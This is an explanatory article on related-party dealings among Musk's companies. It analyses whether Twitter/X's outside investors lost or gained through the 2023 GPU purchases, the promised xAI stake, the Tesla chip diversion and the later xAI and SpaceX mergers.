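Suppose the chips cost $100 million and Musk owns 75 per cent of Twitter and all of xAI. The 75 per cent is close to what the financing of the buyout implies. Musk put in about $25 billion and other investors about $7 billion, according to the news site Electrek.

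| Arrangement | Cost to outside investors | What else changes for them |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter pays and keeps the chips | $25 million | They get a quarter of any gains |
| xAI pays and owns the chips | Nothing | They have no share in the AI business |
| Twitter pays, then xAI repays the cost and takes the chips after prices rise 30 per cent | $25 million until xAI repays | They miss $7.5 million of the rise in value |
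| xAI pays and Twitter uses the chips free | Nothing | They get a quarter of what Twitter saves |

If xAI repays Twitter the $100 million it spent on the chips when they are worth $130 million, xAI receives the $30 million gain. Musk's share of the gain Twitter misses is $22.5 million, but as the owner of xAI he receives all $30 million. He therefore comes out $7.5 million ahead, and the outside investors lose that amount. If prices had fallen 30 per cent instead, the same repayment would have favoured the outside investors by $7.5 million. Twitter would also have gone without its money until xAI repaid it. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, lending xAI $100 million for six months without charge would cost Twitter $5 million.

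If xAI bought the chips from the start, Twitter's outside investors would avoid their $25 million share of the cost, but they could miss out on a quarter stake in an AI company, which would be worth far more than that if the company succeeded. Most new AI companies do not become worth tens of billions of dollars, though, and in May 2023 an investor worried about Twitter's debts might have been glad to leave the risk to Musk.

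The evidence does not show which arrangement the companies used. Musk's e-mail is consistent with either a purchase by xAI or a repayment. The Atlanta records suggest that X paid for and kept at least some AI hardware, though perhaps not the chips from the April order.

The best-documented payments from xAI to X came to light in early 2025. xAI had sent X hundreds of millions of dollars, which helped X pay its bills and meet its debt obligations, according to The Deep Dive's *Musk Used AI Firm’s Cash to Keep X Afloat, Documents Show*. The article summarises a Wall Street Journal report on documents shown to debt investors. xAI may have been paying for data, staff or computing, or supporting X. If xAI got less than it paid for, X's investors gained at the expense of xAI's, who by then included people other than Musk. The article does not connect the money to the 2023 GPUs.

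### The promised quarter of xAI

In November 2023 Musk said that X's equity investors would own 25 per cent of xAI (Fortune, 2023). If outside investors held a quarter of X, as in the example, and received the whole 25 per cent, they would have had the same share of xAI as if Twitter had owned it outright. That would have made up for losing the AI business, at least until xAI issued more shares. But Musk was the largest investor in X. If he took his proportional share, the outside investors would have received a quarter of the 25 per cent, or 6.25 per cent of xAI.

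Musk did not explain which he meant. The Deep Dive pointed out that he also did not say whether investors would receive the shares free or have to buy them in xAI's funding rounds. *Elon Musk's xAI raises $6bn in bid to challenge OpenAI* (2024), a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times, suggests that at least some had to buy. According to people familiar with the talks, backers of X and SpaceX got first refusal on the new shares. Early access was valuable because xAI's valuation roughly doubled between May and November 2024, from $24 billion to about $50 billion. But investors who paid the going price were risking new money rather than being compensated for what Twitter had contributed.

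One participant also told the newspaper that xAI had shut out investors who had raised questions about Musk's other companies. If that is right, the offer partly rewarded loyalty, whereas compensation for Twitter's chips or data would have been due to every shareholder, including those who complained.

In November 2024 the Financial Times reported, according to Teslarati, that Musk had given the backers of his Twitter purchase 25 per cent of xAI. The Information (2024) wrote that he had kept his promise and that the shares might make up for what investors had lost on X. At a valuation of $50 billion, the stake was worth $12.5 billion. Fidelity, one of the investors, had recently valued X almost 80 per cent below the purchase price, which implies a loss of about $5.6 billion on the outside investors' $7 billion. The whole stake would have covered that loss more than twice, but 6.25 per cent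 of xAI, worth about $3.1 billion, would not have covered it. The shares could therefore make up for the outside investors' losses only if at least about 45 per cent of them went to people other than Musk.

X itself held a stake in xAI worth about $6 billion, according to a later report, the Irish Examiner's *X debt shopped along with $6bn sweetener from Elon Musk’s AI bet*. X had not disclosed the stake before banks offered buyers of its debt a claim on it. The Wall Street Journal described documents that put the holding at 10 per cent of xAI, worth about $5 billion. The Deep Dive thought this contradicted Musk's figure, but X's investors could have held another 15 per cent directly. Shares owned by X were worth less to the outside investors than shares in their own names, because X's lenders had first claim on them and Musk benefited in proportion to his majority stake in X. If outside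 investors owned a quarter of X, their part of a $5 billion holding would be $1.25 billion before debts.

X's investors clearly received some interest in xAI, but there is no public share register to confirm that the outsiders got 25 per cent, and no document describes the stake as payment for GPUs. Some investors found the overlap awkward. "You have to be a fiduciary and you're on both sides," one told the Financial Times, meaning that whoever manages such a conflict has a legal duty to both companies.

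### The chips meant for Tesla

In 2023 Musk also had Nvidia send X GPUs meant for Tesla. CNBC reported this in June 2024, drawing on an internal Nvidia memo from December 2023 that Fox Business' *Elon Musk had Nvidia send AI chips intended for Tesla to X* quotes. X got 12,000 H100s, and in exchange Tesla was to receive 12,000 that X had ordered for January and June. The swap therefore delayed Tesla's chips by months but didn't reduce their number.

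Musk confirmed the diversion the same day and wrote that Tesla had no place to turn the chips on, so they would have sat in a warehouse, according to Bloomberg News' *Musk gives explanation for why chips diverted from Tesla to X* (2024). Senator Elizabeth Warren rejected this in an August 2024 letter to Tesla's board, because Musk had told investors that April that Tesla would go from 35,000 Nvidia chips to 85,000 by the end of the year. Her objection is weaker than it looks, because a company can want 50,000 more chips by December and still have had nowhere to plug in 12,000 of them a year earlier. Tesla could test Musk's explanation by publishing when its data centre had power and space. Even if the explanation is true, independent directors had good reason to check it, because Musk was deciding between a company where he held a majority of the votes and one where he was a minority shareholder.

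X's outside investors probably benefited from the swap, since X got scarce chips sooner. Musk's dealings didn't always help or hurt the same companies, so we can't assume that the 2023 plan hurt Twitter.

Tesla shareholders sued over xAI, accusing Musk of breaching his duties and diverting Tesla's resources by founding an AI company that he controlled, after he had said that Tesla would be a major AI developer. On 13 April 2026, Delaware Vice Chancellor Bonnie David dismissed their claims because Tesla's bylaws require such suits to be filed in Texas, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* (2026). She did not decide whether founding xAI had wronged Tesla. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026) predicted an appeal and noted that Texas lets companies restrict suits that shareholders bring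 on a company's behalf.

### The mergers

xAI bought X on 28 March 2025 by exchanging shares. The deal valued X at $33 billion after subtracting its debt, and the combined company at more than $100 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s XAI Deal Offers an Unexpected Win for X Investors* (2025). The X price was slightly more than the roughly $32 billion of equity that Musk and the others had put into the buyout, even though Fidelity had marked X down by almost 80 per cent a few months before. X's improving business and its own xAI shares explain some of the difference. But Musk controlled both sides, and a generous price for X came at the expense of xAI's other shareholders.

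After X and xAI merged, X's former investors owned part of the company that had the chips, the data and the model. But any bill still unpaid between the two companies at the merger would have affected how many xAI shares each X investor should have received.

SpaceX acquired the combined company on 2 February 2026, also by exchanging shares, creating a group worth $1.25 trillion. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) noted that much of xAI's scant revenue came from Musk's other businesses. In a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission that June, Warren (2026) argued that SpaceX's structure "gutted" its shareholders' rights. SpaceX's planned bylaws require anyone suing on the company's behalf to hold, alone or in a group, 3 per cent of its shares, which would be worth $37.5 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

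The section on related-party deals in SpaceX's prospectus lists none between X and xAI for chips, data or hosting. However, SpaceX included old X and xAI deals only if they were still running after the 2026 merger. It also combined the accounts of all three companies back to 2023, which cancels out payments between them, and gave no separate accounts for X or xAI. A 2023 payment from xAI to X for GPUs would therefore not appear in the prospectus.

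SpaceX did disclose AI hardware deals with an outside related party, Valor Equity Partners, the investment firm of SpaceX director Antonio Gracias. An xAI subsidiary has three leases for computing equipment from Valor, with payments totaling about $20.2 billion. SpaceX gives the amount of each lease, how much xAI has paid so far and who guarantees the rest. The same details about the 2023 GPUs would answer most of the questions about Musk's plan.

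### The case for Musk

Most of Twitter's outside investors could look after their own interests. In August 2024, a federal judge unsealed a list of nearly 100 owners that included the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman, Prince Alwaleed and the musician Sean Combs (Fortune, 2024). They invested in a private company that Musk controlled, and could have negotiated for information about deals with his other companies or a veto over them. Some may have done so. Several also invested in xAI, and Ellison's company, Oracle, rented computing power to it, so they knew far more about the arrangement than the public did.

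The other investors have also done well. While X was still losing value, Sherwood News compared their shares to a call option on xAI, which would be cheap and pay off only if xAI's value rose a lot. By May 2026 Twitter's investors owned SpaceX shares that would be worth about $100 billion at its listing, a return of nearly 200 per cent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Backers’ Patience Repaid With $100 Billion SpaceX Stake* (2026). That return would turn the original $32 billion of equity into almost $100 billion, so the $100 billion appears to include Musk's own shares. At the same return, the outsiders' $7 billion would have become about $21 billion.

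It is hard to argue that investors who tripled their money were badly treated overall, and that may be why no X investor is known to have sued over xAI. But under Nevada law, courts judge a deal by its terms at the time, and in May 2023 nobody could count on these gains, which came from the xAI shares and from two mergers whose terms Musk was in a position to set. When he wrote his e-mail, he had not yet publicly promised Twitter's other investors any part of xAI.
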